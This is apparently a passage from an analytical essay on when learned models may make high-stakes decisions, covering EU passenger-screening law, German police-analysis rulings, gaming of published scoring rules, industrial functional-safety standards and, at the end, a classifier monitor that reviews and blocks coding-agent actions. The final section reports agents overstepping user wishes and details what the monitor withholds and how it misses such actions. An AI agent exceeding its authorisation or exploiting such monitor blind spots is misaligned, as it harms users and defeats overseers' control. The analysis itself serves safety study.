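The court's other conditions apply to criteria of any origin. Criteria may not rest on characteristics such as race, religion or health, or put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, even if the wording is neutral. They must target people whom police could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and must take account of circumstances in a person's favour as well as those against them. The unit must also review its criteria regularly and use experience to reduce false hits, so "pre-determined" criteria cannot be permanent.

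Under paragraphs 205 to 208, member states must give reviewing officials clear rules and objective criteria for confirming or rejecting a hit. Units must also document all their processing, including the human review, so that others can verify it was lawful. Where the official's result differs from the software's, the authorities must prefer the official's.

### Three readings, tested on a frozen model

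Suppose a passenger information unit trains a model on past cases once a year, a senior official approves it, and it does not change until the next year's version replaces it. Whether this is lawful depends on how one reads paragraph 194.

| Gate | Reading 1: no machine learning | Reading 2: no systems that change themselves | Reading 3: no change without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that officials write and amend | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
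| Frozen model, retrained and approved once a year | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the approval covers the criteria |
| Model that adjusts itself nightly, with an official reviewing each change | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the review covers the criteria |
| Model that adjusts itself with no review | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The judgment gives some support for a ban on all machine learning. The court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same, and its objection to opacity refers to artificial intelligence in general. But if the court had meant to exclude every learned model, it would not have needed to mention modification without human review. Neither objection applies to every learned model, since a frozen model modifies nothing and a short scorecard with fitted points isn't opaque.

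Commentators have mostly avoided the broadest reading. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous but thinks it allows machine learning for setting the criteria under very strict conditions. Thönnes and Vavoula call the scope of the ban debatable and are sure only that the court insists on meaningful human intervention. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. On that reading, the main concern would be the yearly training, when an algorithm develops the new criteria, rather than the model in use.

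The second reading fits the word "pre-determined" well, because a frozen model's criteria exist before the passenger books. But it does not account for the phrase "without human intervention or review". The third reading accounts for the whole sentence and seems the strongest. It also fits the court's requirement that units keep updating their criteria.

On that reading, the official should be able to find out the model's criteria and their weights before approving it, because those were the court's concern. With a ten-factor scorecard, the official can ask why a one-way ticket counts for three points and remove that factor if the answer is poor. The official can also check how often a large neural network was right about past passengers, but that check reviews its performance without showing what its criteria are. The court's objection to opacity would also still apply, because freezing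 the network doesn't make it any less opaque.

The demand for criteria fixed in advance is therefore a good reason to bar systems that change their own rules while in use, but it is no reason to bar a fitted scorecard that a responsible official has read and adopted.

A learned scorecard may still have trouble meeting one of the court's other conditions. The court suggested that criteria could draw on travellers' conduct that, in the authorities' experience, points to involvement in crime. An algorithm finds only correlations, and Gerards warns that it may use a preference for travelling by bus or the distance from home to the airport, which can indicate ethnicity or religion. An official who can't explain why such a factor suggests smuggling should probably remove it, even if that makes the scorecard somewhat less accurate.

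Freezing a model also has drawbacks. Gerards notes that a model quickly loses its relevance if it cannot adapt to new data. If a unit retrains its model only once a year, smugglers have up to a year to exploit whatever they learn about its criteria.

### When people write the profiles

Gerards thinks the court prefers criteria that people set, or at least apply or check, but doubts that human involvement would protect travellers from discrimination, because "human beings, too, are prone to stereotyped thinking". The patterns officials believe they have noticed can be very stigmatising. It is also far from obvious that profiles made by people would produce fewer false hits or be more transparent.

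Officers who mostly search young men from one region will find most of their contraband on young men from that region. This will seem to confirm their profile, although they have searched hardly anyone else. A model trained on the records of those searches would learn the same profile. Banning learned models would still leave the officers' profile in place.

Writing the profile down helps because a supervisor can read it and object. The unit can also run it on past bookings to see which groups it flags, though it could test a learned model in the same way. Gerards trusts the court's procedural safeguards, such as documentation and access for judges, more than human intervention. She would have liked the court to go further and allow learned models only if their developers built protections against discrimination into the training.

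### How people adapt to published criteria

The main objection to published criteria is that people will change their behaviour to get around them. Suppose that 10,000 people fly a certain route each month and 10 of them are drug couriers. A rule that flags last-minute tickets bought with cash picks out 8 of the couriers and 40 harmless passengers, so one in six flagged passengers is a courier. The police then publish the rule, and 7 of those 8 couriers start booking a week earlier and paying by card. The harmless passengers have no reason to change their habits, so the rule now flags 41 people, of whom one is a courier.

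Adapting to a rule isn't always cheating. A loan applicant who reads a scorecard and catches up on late payments may really have become a better risk. Publishing a rule does the most damage when a factor is only a sign of danger and is easy to fake. For example, a courier can pay by card to avoid suspicion and still make the delivery.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, model this choice. Suppose a rule pays a person β for each extra unit of some behaviour, and changing that behaviour by d units costs the person ½cd², where c measures how hard it is to change. The person's net gain is

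βd − ½cd²

which is largest at d = β/c. People therefore change most where the rule gives a behaviour a large weight and the behaviour is easy to alter. Standard methods fit the weights to people's natural behaviour, x, as if it would stay the same. The researchers' method instead chooses the weights that will predict best once everyone has moved from x to x + β/c.

To test the method, the researchers gave a smartphone app to 1,557 people in Nairobi. The app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which base credit decisions on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. In some weeks participants got the same payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app rewarded a single action, for instance with 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how much people would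 change their behaviour for a reward.

Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls. The researchers estimated that a reward of 0.4 US cents per outgoing text would lead a typical participant to send about 11 more texts a week, while the same reward for outgoing calls would add less than one call.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or a manipulation-aware rule. They also randomized whether people were told only the target or were shown the formula and given an earnings calculator. The standard rule for income deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware rule cut this to 0.1 cents and left the weight on outgoing calls almost the same.

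The table shows the typical gap, across all targets, between what people received under a rule and what they should have received given their true characteristics.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The manipulation-aware rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, so switching rules removed more than half of the increase. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all targets, but not for income alone.

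The experiment is good evidence that openness makes predictions less accurate and that careful design can reduce the loss. The loss could be very different at a border. The app's predictions were weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and participants stood to gain only a few dollars. A courier has far more at stake. No government could run a randomised trial on couriers to learn which of their habits are hard to fake, and guessing is unreliable. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how easily Kenyans would manipulate each behaviour, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements.

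All the rules in this stage were learned, and each used at most three factors. Participants could exploit them because they knew the formulas, and could have exploited formulas written by a committee just as easily. The risk of gaming is therefore an argument against publishing criteria, whether people or algorithms wrote them.

Neither secrecy nor frequent retraining fully protects criteria from manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in one day. In their simulations, refitting the standard rule each time people adapted brought it close to the manipulation-aware rule after about four rounds, but then its performance began to deteriorate. For predicting intelligence, it eventually became worse than before any retraining. This weakens one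 practical argument for self-learning systems, that they keep up with people who try to evade them.

### Criteria that a judge can see and a traveller may not

The CJEU did not require units to publish their criteria. While the authorities are still handling a case, they need not reveal the criteria or the programs to the traveller, but they must make sure the traveller understands enough about how they work to decide whether to go to court.

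Once the case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The traveller must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk. Even if no one sues, the unit's data protection officer and the national supervisory authority monitor whether the processing is lawful and free of discrimination.

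This arrangement keeps the criteria from the public while letting someone independent check them. It works only if the judge can understand what the authorities hand over. In a closed hearing, a judge can ask what evidence supports a secret rule about cash payments, but could learn little from the weights of a large neural network.

Even under this arrangement, smugglers who sue may learn the criteria and pass them on, because drug smuggling doesn't always threaten state security. It is also hard to explain how a criterion works without giving it away. Telling travellers that the timing of their booking mattered reveals part of the rule, but telling them only that software compares bookings with profiles gives them little basis for deciding whether to sue.

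Travellers also need to know that the software flagged them, because someone whom police quietly investigate after a flight may otherwise never find out that there was a decision to challenge. Thönnes and Vavoula think the judgment implies a duty to notify people after an official confirms a hit, but when they wrote in 2023, neither the directive nor most national laws expressly included one.

### The German ruling on police databases

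Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar problem the following year, with data the police already held. Since 2017 the state of Hesse had used hessenDATA, a platform built on the Gotham software of the US company Palantir. It linked police databases on crimes, cases and people, along with material such as phone traffic data. According to the court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the state reported that 2,099 people had access and that police used the platform in about 14,000 cases a year. In about 12,000 of those, they were trying to prevent serious crimes before any specific danger had arisen.

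The court struck down Hamburg's version of this precautionary power, which police had never used. It allowed Hesse to keep its version until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions. According to bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Hesse was not using AI, but its law was broad enough to permit it, so the court set standards for AI as well.

Those standards work as a sliding scale. If specific facts already point to a foreseeable incident and to particular people, the police may use fairly intrusive methods to protect interests such as life or national security. To let them act earlier, the legislature must restrict the data and methods enough to make the intrusion much less serious. In particular, the statute must explicitly rule out self-learning systems. Hamburg's legislature had changed "analysis" to "interpretation" in its bill, mainly to signal that the law did not involve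 self-learning algorithms. That change could hardly meet the court's standard, because it only hinted at the exclusion.

In other police work, the Federal Constitutional Court allows self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for their being harder to scrutinise. It worries that such systems refine police profiles or create new ones, and drift away from what people programmed. But it also recognises that software with fixed, hand-programmed functions can be too complex for its users or the people it affects to follow. Complex methods of matching data therefore need legal protections even when the software does not learn.

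A frozen model with yearly approval doesn't fit neatly into either of the German court's categories, because it does not evolve in use but nobody programmed its criteria. The court's concern about drifting away from human programming would apply to the model's training, but its concern about systems that keep producing new profiles would not apply to a model that stays fixed. A legislature that wanted to allow the use of frozen models before there is an identifiable danger would be wise to define "self-learning" in the statute.

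The ruling goes further than the CJEU on publication. A statute that leaves details to the police must require them to set out, in general terms, the requirements and criteria for their analyses, and to document these reliably and publish them. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so few cases reach the courts, which would otherwise clarify the rules. Publication also lets data protection officers check police practice against the published criteria. Police don't have to publish the search terms for a live investigation, so this helps people avoid detection less than publishing a scorecard would.

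On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised to create a legal basis for the state's own police analysis system in light of the judgment, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reported.

### National laws and the travel authorisation system

Member states have been slow to adjust their passenger screening. In November 2022, members of the European Parliament complained that governments were trying to get around the *Ligue des droits humains* judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. They were mainly concerned with the court's limits on screening flights within the EU, not with machine learning.

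The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, followed up almost three years after the judgment with its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). Even then, a summary by the Maltese regulator, IDPC's *EDPB adopts statement on the implementation of the PNR directive* (2025), described an urgent need to amend national laws. A new version in July 2026 changed only a footnote. These documents do not settle which reading of paragraph 194 is right.

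The same questions arise for the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), through which visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply for permission to travel. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, a central unit will check each application against databases and a watchlist and run it through a profiling tool. The unit defines the tool's "specific risk indicators", which the law requires to be targeted and proportionate. National officials must review any hits by hand before approving or refusing the application. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, gave the planned launch as autumn 2026.

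ETIAS applicants have one advantage over air passengers, because they have asked for a decision and will know if they are refused. In late 2025 the system's Fundamental Rights Guidance Board issued advice on giving applicants clear reasons and access to their files, and on being transparent when a refusal relies on algorithmic profiling. But Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that the legal remedies in ETIAS are still poorly suited to decisions officials make with the help of algorithms.

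The board, whose function is only advisory, also has a role before anybody applies. Its mandate, set out in Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*, lets the officials responsible for the screening rules ask for its opinion on the rules and risk indicators. In 2025 the board discussed how to assess risk indicators in advance, according to *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). FRA reported that by April 2026 the board was discussing evaluations of the rules both before and after use.

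## Proof before use, and the safety functions of machines

A border unit can change its criteria after finding that it has flagged the wrong travellers, but engineers have to show that a chemical plant's protective equipment works before it is needed, because a failure could burst a vessel. They developed their methods of proof for hardware and short programs, and the difficulty of applying those methods to learned models is one of the strongest arguments for a bar.

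### A pressure trip

A vessel might have three pressure sensors, a valve on its feed pipe, and a small controller that closes the valve whenever at least two of the sensors read above 40 bar. Engineers call this a trip. It is an example of a safety function, an automatic action that brings equipment to a safe state when a particular danger arises. Slides from NTNU (2024), a Norwegian technical university, divide such a function into input elements (here, the sensors), a logic solver (the controller) and final elements (the valve).

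The logic fits on one line:

close the valve if (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Each sensor is either above the limit or not, so there are eight combinations, and four of them close the valve. An engineer can feed all eight to the controller and watch what the valve does. The vote also guards against a broken sensor, because one stuck at a high reading can't shut the plant down by itself, and one stuck at a low reading can't stop the other two from closing the valve. If each sensor misses high pressure once in 100 times, independently of the others, at least two will miss it only about once in 3,400 times. That independence may well not hold, because a single blocked pipe could stop all three from detecting high pressure.

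*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, shows how engineers trace a safety requirement through a design. They start with the sentence "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" and end with a specific pressure transmitter and the input card channel it is wired to. A reviewer can follow the chain in either direction and find any missing link.

Real controllers are a little more complicated. If each sensor also reports whether it is healthy, there are 64 combinations, which an engineer can still list. But nobody can list every possible camera image, even for a tiny image of 100 by 100 pixels that are each either black or white, because there are 2^10,000 of them, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

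The trip is easy to check because its logic is small, not because a person wrote it. If an algorithm had picked the 40-bar limit from plant records, the trip would contain a learned number, but checking the same eight combinations would still cover its logic. Engineers determine separately whether 40 is the right number, based on the strength of the vessel. Hand-written software can also be far too large to check in this way.

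Safety engineers once had a similar dispute about software. Lundteigen recounts that simple relays carried out the logic of safety systems until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many professionals doubted that anyone should trust them with safety. They thought software was less transparent than wiring and too easy to modify, and that its faults could stay hidden for years. The industry eventually accepted software, but under heavy restrictions. Safety programmers avoid features that are hard to verify, such as recursion and unconditional jumps. One language for an ABB safety controller doesn't even allow loops. Developers of learned models can take some hope from this precedent, but their models may have to become much simpler first.

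### Integrity levels and the arithmetic of testing

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more risk a safety function has to remove, the higher the level it must meet. Lundteigen gives the failure probabilities below for functions needed less than once a year. The last column is the number of tests a function would have to pass, without any failures, to give 95% confidence that it meets at least that level.

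| Level | Allowed chance of failing when needed | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To see where these numbers come from, suppose a function really fails with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers want this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a function that bad would probably have revealed itself:

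(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 3,000 trials, and for 1 in 10,000, about 30,000. One failure raises the 3,000 to about 4,700.

The testing burden is greater for functions that work continuously, for which IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the same arithmetic, a tester would need 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years for one machine, or more than three years for a thousand machines running day and night.

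Engineers can show that a pressure trip is safe without waiting for 3,000 emergencies. They use records of similar parts to estimate how often its sensors and valves will break, and they test the installed parts at regular intervals. These calculations don't capture every design error, so the higher levels also require stricter methods for writing and reviewing software. Much of the proof therefore depends on review, which is difficult with a large neural network.

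The international standards bodies ISO and IEC examined the problem in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report considers whether each technique in IEC 61508 works for AI. Many do, including failure analysis and requirements tracing. Others work for the ordinary code that runs a network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

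One of these is checking that tests have exercised every branch of a program. In the pressure trip, that means testing each condition that could close the valve. A neural network typically has no such branches. It performs the same kinds of calculation on every input, so a test on one image can exercise nearly all of its code while revealing almost nothing about how it will handle the next image. Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that small changes to a given input won't change a network's answer, but such proofs are hard to scale to large networks, and TR 5469 describes a formal proof of a whole AI system as hardly possible.

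That leaves statistical testing as the main evidence for a large network. It can give assurance at the lower levels, where a few hundred good trials are enough. At the higher levels, the value of the testing depends on whether the trials resemble the conditions in which the network will operate.

### Why "representative" is hard to guarantee

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will face in use. Suppose a network correctly detects workers near a machine in 3,000 camera images, all taken in summer. If workers wear dark, bulky coats in winter, those results are weak evidence of how often the network will miss workers then. Conditions in a plant also change when the operator buys a new raw material, replaces a sensor or alters the process. The images must also be independent, and 3,000 frames of the same worker crossing the same floor may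 count as little more than one trial.

A random sample may contain no rare dangers, so TR 5469 suggests including such events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. This is sensible, but someone has to think of the events first, and the results no longer show the overall failure rate directly.

A deliberate attack violates the assumption. Suppose a network gives the wrong answer for one input in a million. It would probably pass all 3,000 trials if the inputs came from ordinary use. But an attacker who can find the bad input and present it every time raises the failure rate to 100%. Adding carefully chosen noise to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can change a network's answer.

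Attackers can defeat a pressure trip too, for example by faking the readings of two sensors. But engineers can work out from the trip's logic that faking two sensors is enough to defeat it, and then protect the wiring. They have no comparable list of the inputs that would fool a large network.

Changing the model also weakens the old evidence. A team that retrains a network after 3,000 successful trials has a new, untested network, although some of the old results may still be informative. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour moves steadily away from what anyone tested. This is a more practical reason to freeze a machine's model than the legal one the EU's Court of Justice gave for passenger screening.

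### What the industrial standards allow

IEC 61508 does not clearly forbid AI, though people often cite it as doing so. *Digital Train Control* (Milburn and Erskine, 2019) and an engineer's blog post from Analog Devices, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, both report that the standard rates AI as "positively not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The full name of the entry is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests that its drafters had in mind software that repairs faults in a running system, not a learned model that decides when to close a valve. The blog post also cites a passage in another part of the standard that is favorable to using AI to support supervisory actions.

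Lundteigen reaches a stricter conclusion with a better argument. She argues that the current edition of the standard, from 2010, does not permit AI, because a learned model can't readily provide four properties that the standard expects of safety software: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A learned model's specification is implicit in its training data, so a reviewer has no written statement to compare the model with. These objections apply fully to a deep network but hardly at all to a fitted table with three rows.

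TR 5469 makes this distinction explicit by sorting AI into three classes. For class I, developers can apply the existing safety standards. For class II, those standards cover only part of the problem, but developers can identify extra methods for the rest. For class III, no known method would reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III, but a model of a well-understood physical relationship may be transparent and complete enough to meet the existing standards.

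The report also considers what the AI is for and whether it may keep learning during use. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Role of the AI | Example | Learning during use |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision in a safety function | A network that decides when to close the valve | No |
| Assists the safety system without deciding | A program that spots a failing sensor | No |
| Helps people develop the safety system | A tool that generates or tests the trip logic | No |
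| Sits outside but affects the safety function | An optimiser that changes how often the trip has to act | No |
| Sits outside and cannot affect it | A scheduling program on a separate computer | Possible |

Class III technology is acceptable only in the last row. But TR 5469 is guidance, and a developer can't get a safety certificate just by following it.

The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably include these classes. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, but covers class II only in combination with further requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It does not cover class III. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 may take longer, because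 ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists one of its parts as still a committee draft in April 2026.

The engineering profession is therefore moving from a near-ban towards conditional permission, but it hasn't finished writing the conditions. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications is an open question. Railways are moving more cautiously. A planned amendment to the railway software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge AI's potential and give examples of its use, but only in areas that are not safety-critical.

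### Aviation and machinery rules

Aviation regulators distinguish frozen models from adaptive ones, which keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls frozen models "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI. Guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the same year covers only models frozen at the time of approval. This fits aircraft certification, in which a regulator approves a particular design and expects every aircraft of that type to match it.

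EU law on factory machines uses a similar distinction but with a milder consequence. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, counts software as a possible safety component. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of industrial safety equipment. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that must pass an outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers may still sell components that pass.

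It is unclear whether a frozen network has "self-evolving behaviour". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) thinks it does, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains when training stops. That is a good reason to want an outside assessment of frozen networks, but it fits the wording less well, since a frozen network's behaviour no longer evolves.

In July 2026, the EU changed the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will be only in the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission must set them out in a further legal act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline for that act as 2 August 2028. Manufacturers should then need only one assessment instead of two, but they may have to work under the Machinery Regulation for about a year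 and a half before they know its detailed requirements for AI.

### The December 2025 guidance on industrial control

Nine agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the most direct official advice against using AI in safety decisions. In that document, CISA and ASD's ACSC say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control. NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced the advice on 3 December 2025.

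The agencies' main reason is reliability. AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions independently, and a language model can give an operator false information that sounds plausible. They also worry that models become less accurate as processes change, that attackers can manipulate them into bypassing safety measures, and that engineers can't easily diagnose errors they can't explain. False alarms tire operators and may lead them to make mistakes. Some AI systems may be too slow for equipment that needs an answer within a strict time limit.

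It is less clear how far the warning applies beyond language models. The guidance defines AI so broadly that the term includes some hand-written control logic and even a class of existing safety systems, so the warning can't sensibly apply to everything the guidance calls AI. "AI such as LLMs" presumably includes other large, unpredictable models, but it is unclear whether it includes a small frozen classifier.

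The agencies accept many other uses of machine learning, such as looking for early signs of equipment trouble, predicting when a generator will need maintenance, and making recommendations to operators. They also list small, pre-trained models that run on some modern controllers for tasks that include "maintaining a known safe state", which is close to a safety function. They generally place language models in higher-level business systems that may work on data exported from the plant.

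Where AI does affect a process, the guidance recommends that operators be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. It advises them to set performance thresholds in advance, so that the plant reverts to a non-AI system when the AI falls below them, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. The guidance is voluntary, but ignoring it could count against an operator in an investigation after an accident.

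### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can often get the benefits of a complex model without proving that it is safe, by letting it run the process and adding a simple, verified monitor to guard against danger. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the heating of a pressure vessel to maximize output, and the vessel can safely hold 43 bar. The engineers would proceed roughly as follows.

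1. They work out the fastest that pressure can rise, whatever the controller does. Say it is 0.5 bar per second with the heater at full power.
2. They add up the delays. The sensors report once a second, and shutting off the heat and the feed takes four seconds, so up to five seconds can pass before a trip takes effect.
3. They calculate that pressure could rise by another 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 bar in that time. The trip must therefore act at 40.5 bar or below, and they choose 40 to leave some room for sensor error.
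4. They program the monitor to pass on the controller's commands below 40 bar. Once two sensors exceed 40, it ignores the controller and shuts off both the heat and the feed.
5. They test and review the monitor, including its sensors and valve, to the required integrity level.

The proof doesn't depend on the network. Provided the monitor works and the engineers were right about the 0.5, the vessel would stay below 43 bar even if the controller were badly trained or an attacker had taken it over. The monitor also needs its own sensors and a computer the controller can't alter, or the same fault could disable both the controller and the monitor.

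TR 5469 describes this arrangement, in which a monitor switches to a safe back-up, and another that restricts the model's output to a safe range. Both have drawbacks. If the limits are too tight, the model can do no more than the limiter would do alone, so there is no point in installing the model. Limits are also harder to calculate for systems with momentum, such as a moving crane, which can be within bounds but already certain to leave them. For these systems, engineers have to find a set of states from which the back-up can always keep the system safe. Such sets tend to be conservative, which sacrifices some of the model's performance.

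A learned controller can also make dangerous events more frequent without changing the monitor. Lundteigen calculates the rate of dangerous events as the rate at which the safety function has to act multiplied by its chance of failing. Suppose a trip fails once in 200 times. If it has to act once every ten years, a dangerous event follows about once in 2,000 years. If a new controller runs the process closer to the limit and the trip has to act every other year, a dangerous event follows about once in 400 years. This is why TR 5469 doesn't treat such a controller as harmless and would have its developers freeze it.

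Even so, the monitor greatly weakens the case for excluding learned models from dangerous plants altogether. The need for proof before use supports barring them from the final safeguard against harm, but they can do almost anything else. The same need gives a natural test for the bar, which is whether engineers can verify the safeguard to the level the danger requires.

### Hazards that only learned perception can detect

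The monitor works because a sensor can measure pressure directly, whereas no sensor can directly measure whether something is a pedestrian. To recognise a person in a camera image, a vehicle needs a model that has learned from examples. If preventing the accident depends on recognising people, that model is part of the safety function.

Simple sensors can sometimes replace a learned model. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object, and a warehouse truck can stop for anything that comes too close. At 5 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking, the truck stops in less than a metre. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres. A car that stopped for any object within that distance would be useless in a city street, where parked cars and lamp posts are always closer. The car therefore has to tell a child at the kerb from a litter bin.

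In these cases, barring learned models would mean barring the machine or requiring a human driver, whose perception nobody can verify either. The objection is sound, and it is enough to reject any rule that every safety function must run on hand-written logic. Car makers had also started using AI before the standards were ready. The Analog Devices post, from around 2018, reported that the main standard for car electronics did not mention AI, although new vehicles apparently used it widely. ISO (2024) has since published a specification for AI in road vehicles.

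Developers of such systems have to rely on statistical evidence, despite its weaknesses. TR 5469 says that a function that detects people should be tested on a large database, sized according to the target failure rate and the desired confidence. To show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, developers need to test the function on about 30,000 independent scenes with a person in them, with no misses.

Combining two detectors can reduce misses, though usually by less than one would hope. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If the second also misses a tenth of the people the first misses, both will fail one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Two networks trained on the same images are likely to miss some of the same people, so TR 5469 recommends using different teams, data, labelling rules and kinds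 of sensor.

Another option is to let the learned detector trigger a stop but never cancel one. A warehouse truck could keep its laser scanner and add a camera that recognises people further away. If the camera's network misses someone, the scanner protects them as well as it did before, as long as nobody has raised the truck's speed because of the camera. If the network detects a person who isn't there, the truck stops unnecessarily, which wastes time but seldom hurts anyone.

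That arrangement works only if the machine can stop safely. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a shadow may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. For such machines, a false alarm can be as dangerous as a missed hazard, so developers need strong evidence about both error rates.

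## AI monitors that decide whether to block other AI systems

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending data to a website. A coding agent asked to tidy up a project may delete the wrong files, and no sensor can measure whether the user wanted a file deleted. At first, developers made the agent ask its user before each action. Many now use a monitor, usually another learned model, that reviews the agent's proposed actions and can block them.

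### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode sorts actions as follows.

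1. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading files or searching text. Users can add commands to the list, but auto mode ignores additions known to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. The agent may write and edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can inspect those edits later and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a learned classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

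The classifier is a language model with written instructions, and it works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logs and sending internal data outside the company. After applying these rules and a few exceptions, the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. Users can read and edit the rules, but not the learned weights that apply them.

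The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also withholds the output of earlier commands, so if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. A hand-written rule, which needs only a counter, stops the agent and brings in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the process ends.

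### How often it is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The classifier missed about nine of these (17%), but because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

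To see what these rates mean in use, assume an illustrative base rate of 10 dangerous actions per 10,000.

| Out of 10,000 actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9 | 8 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 1 | 2 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

The full classifier blocks about 48 actions, 8 of which are dangerous, and lets 2 other dangerous actions through. The second stage prevents some 800 mistaken blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, just 2% of the blocks would be correct.

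One correct block in six is about equal to the highest share of correct hits that EU passenger screening achieved. But a mistaken hit can lead police to examine a traveller's records, whereas a coding agent usually only has to retry once after a mistaken block. An operator can therefore tolerate many more false positives from this kind of monitor. These false positives should also seldom trigger the hard stop, because at a rate of 0.4% an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to receive 20 mistaken denials. The denials may cluster, though, since a blocked agent often tries something similar next.

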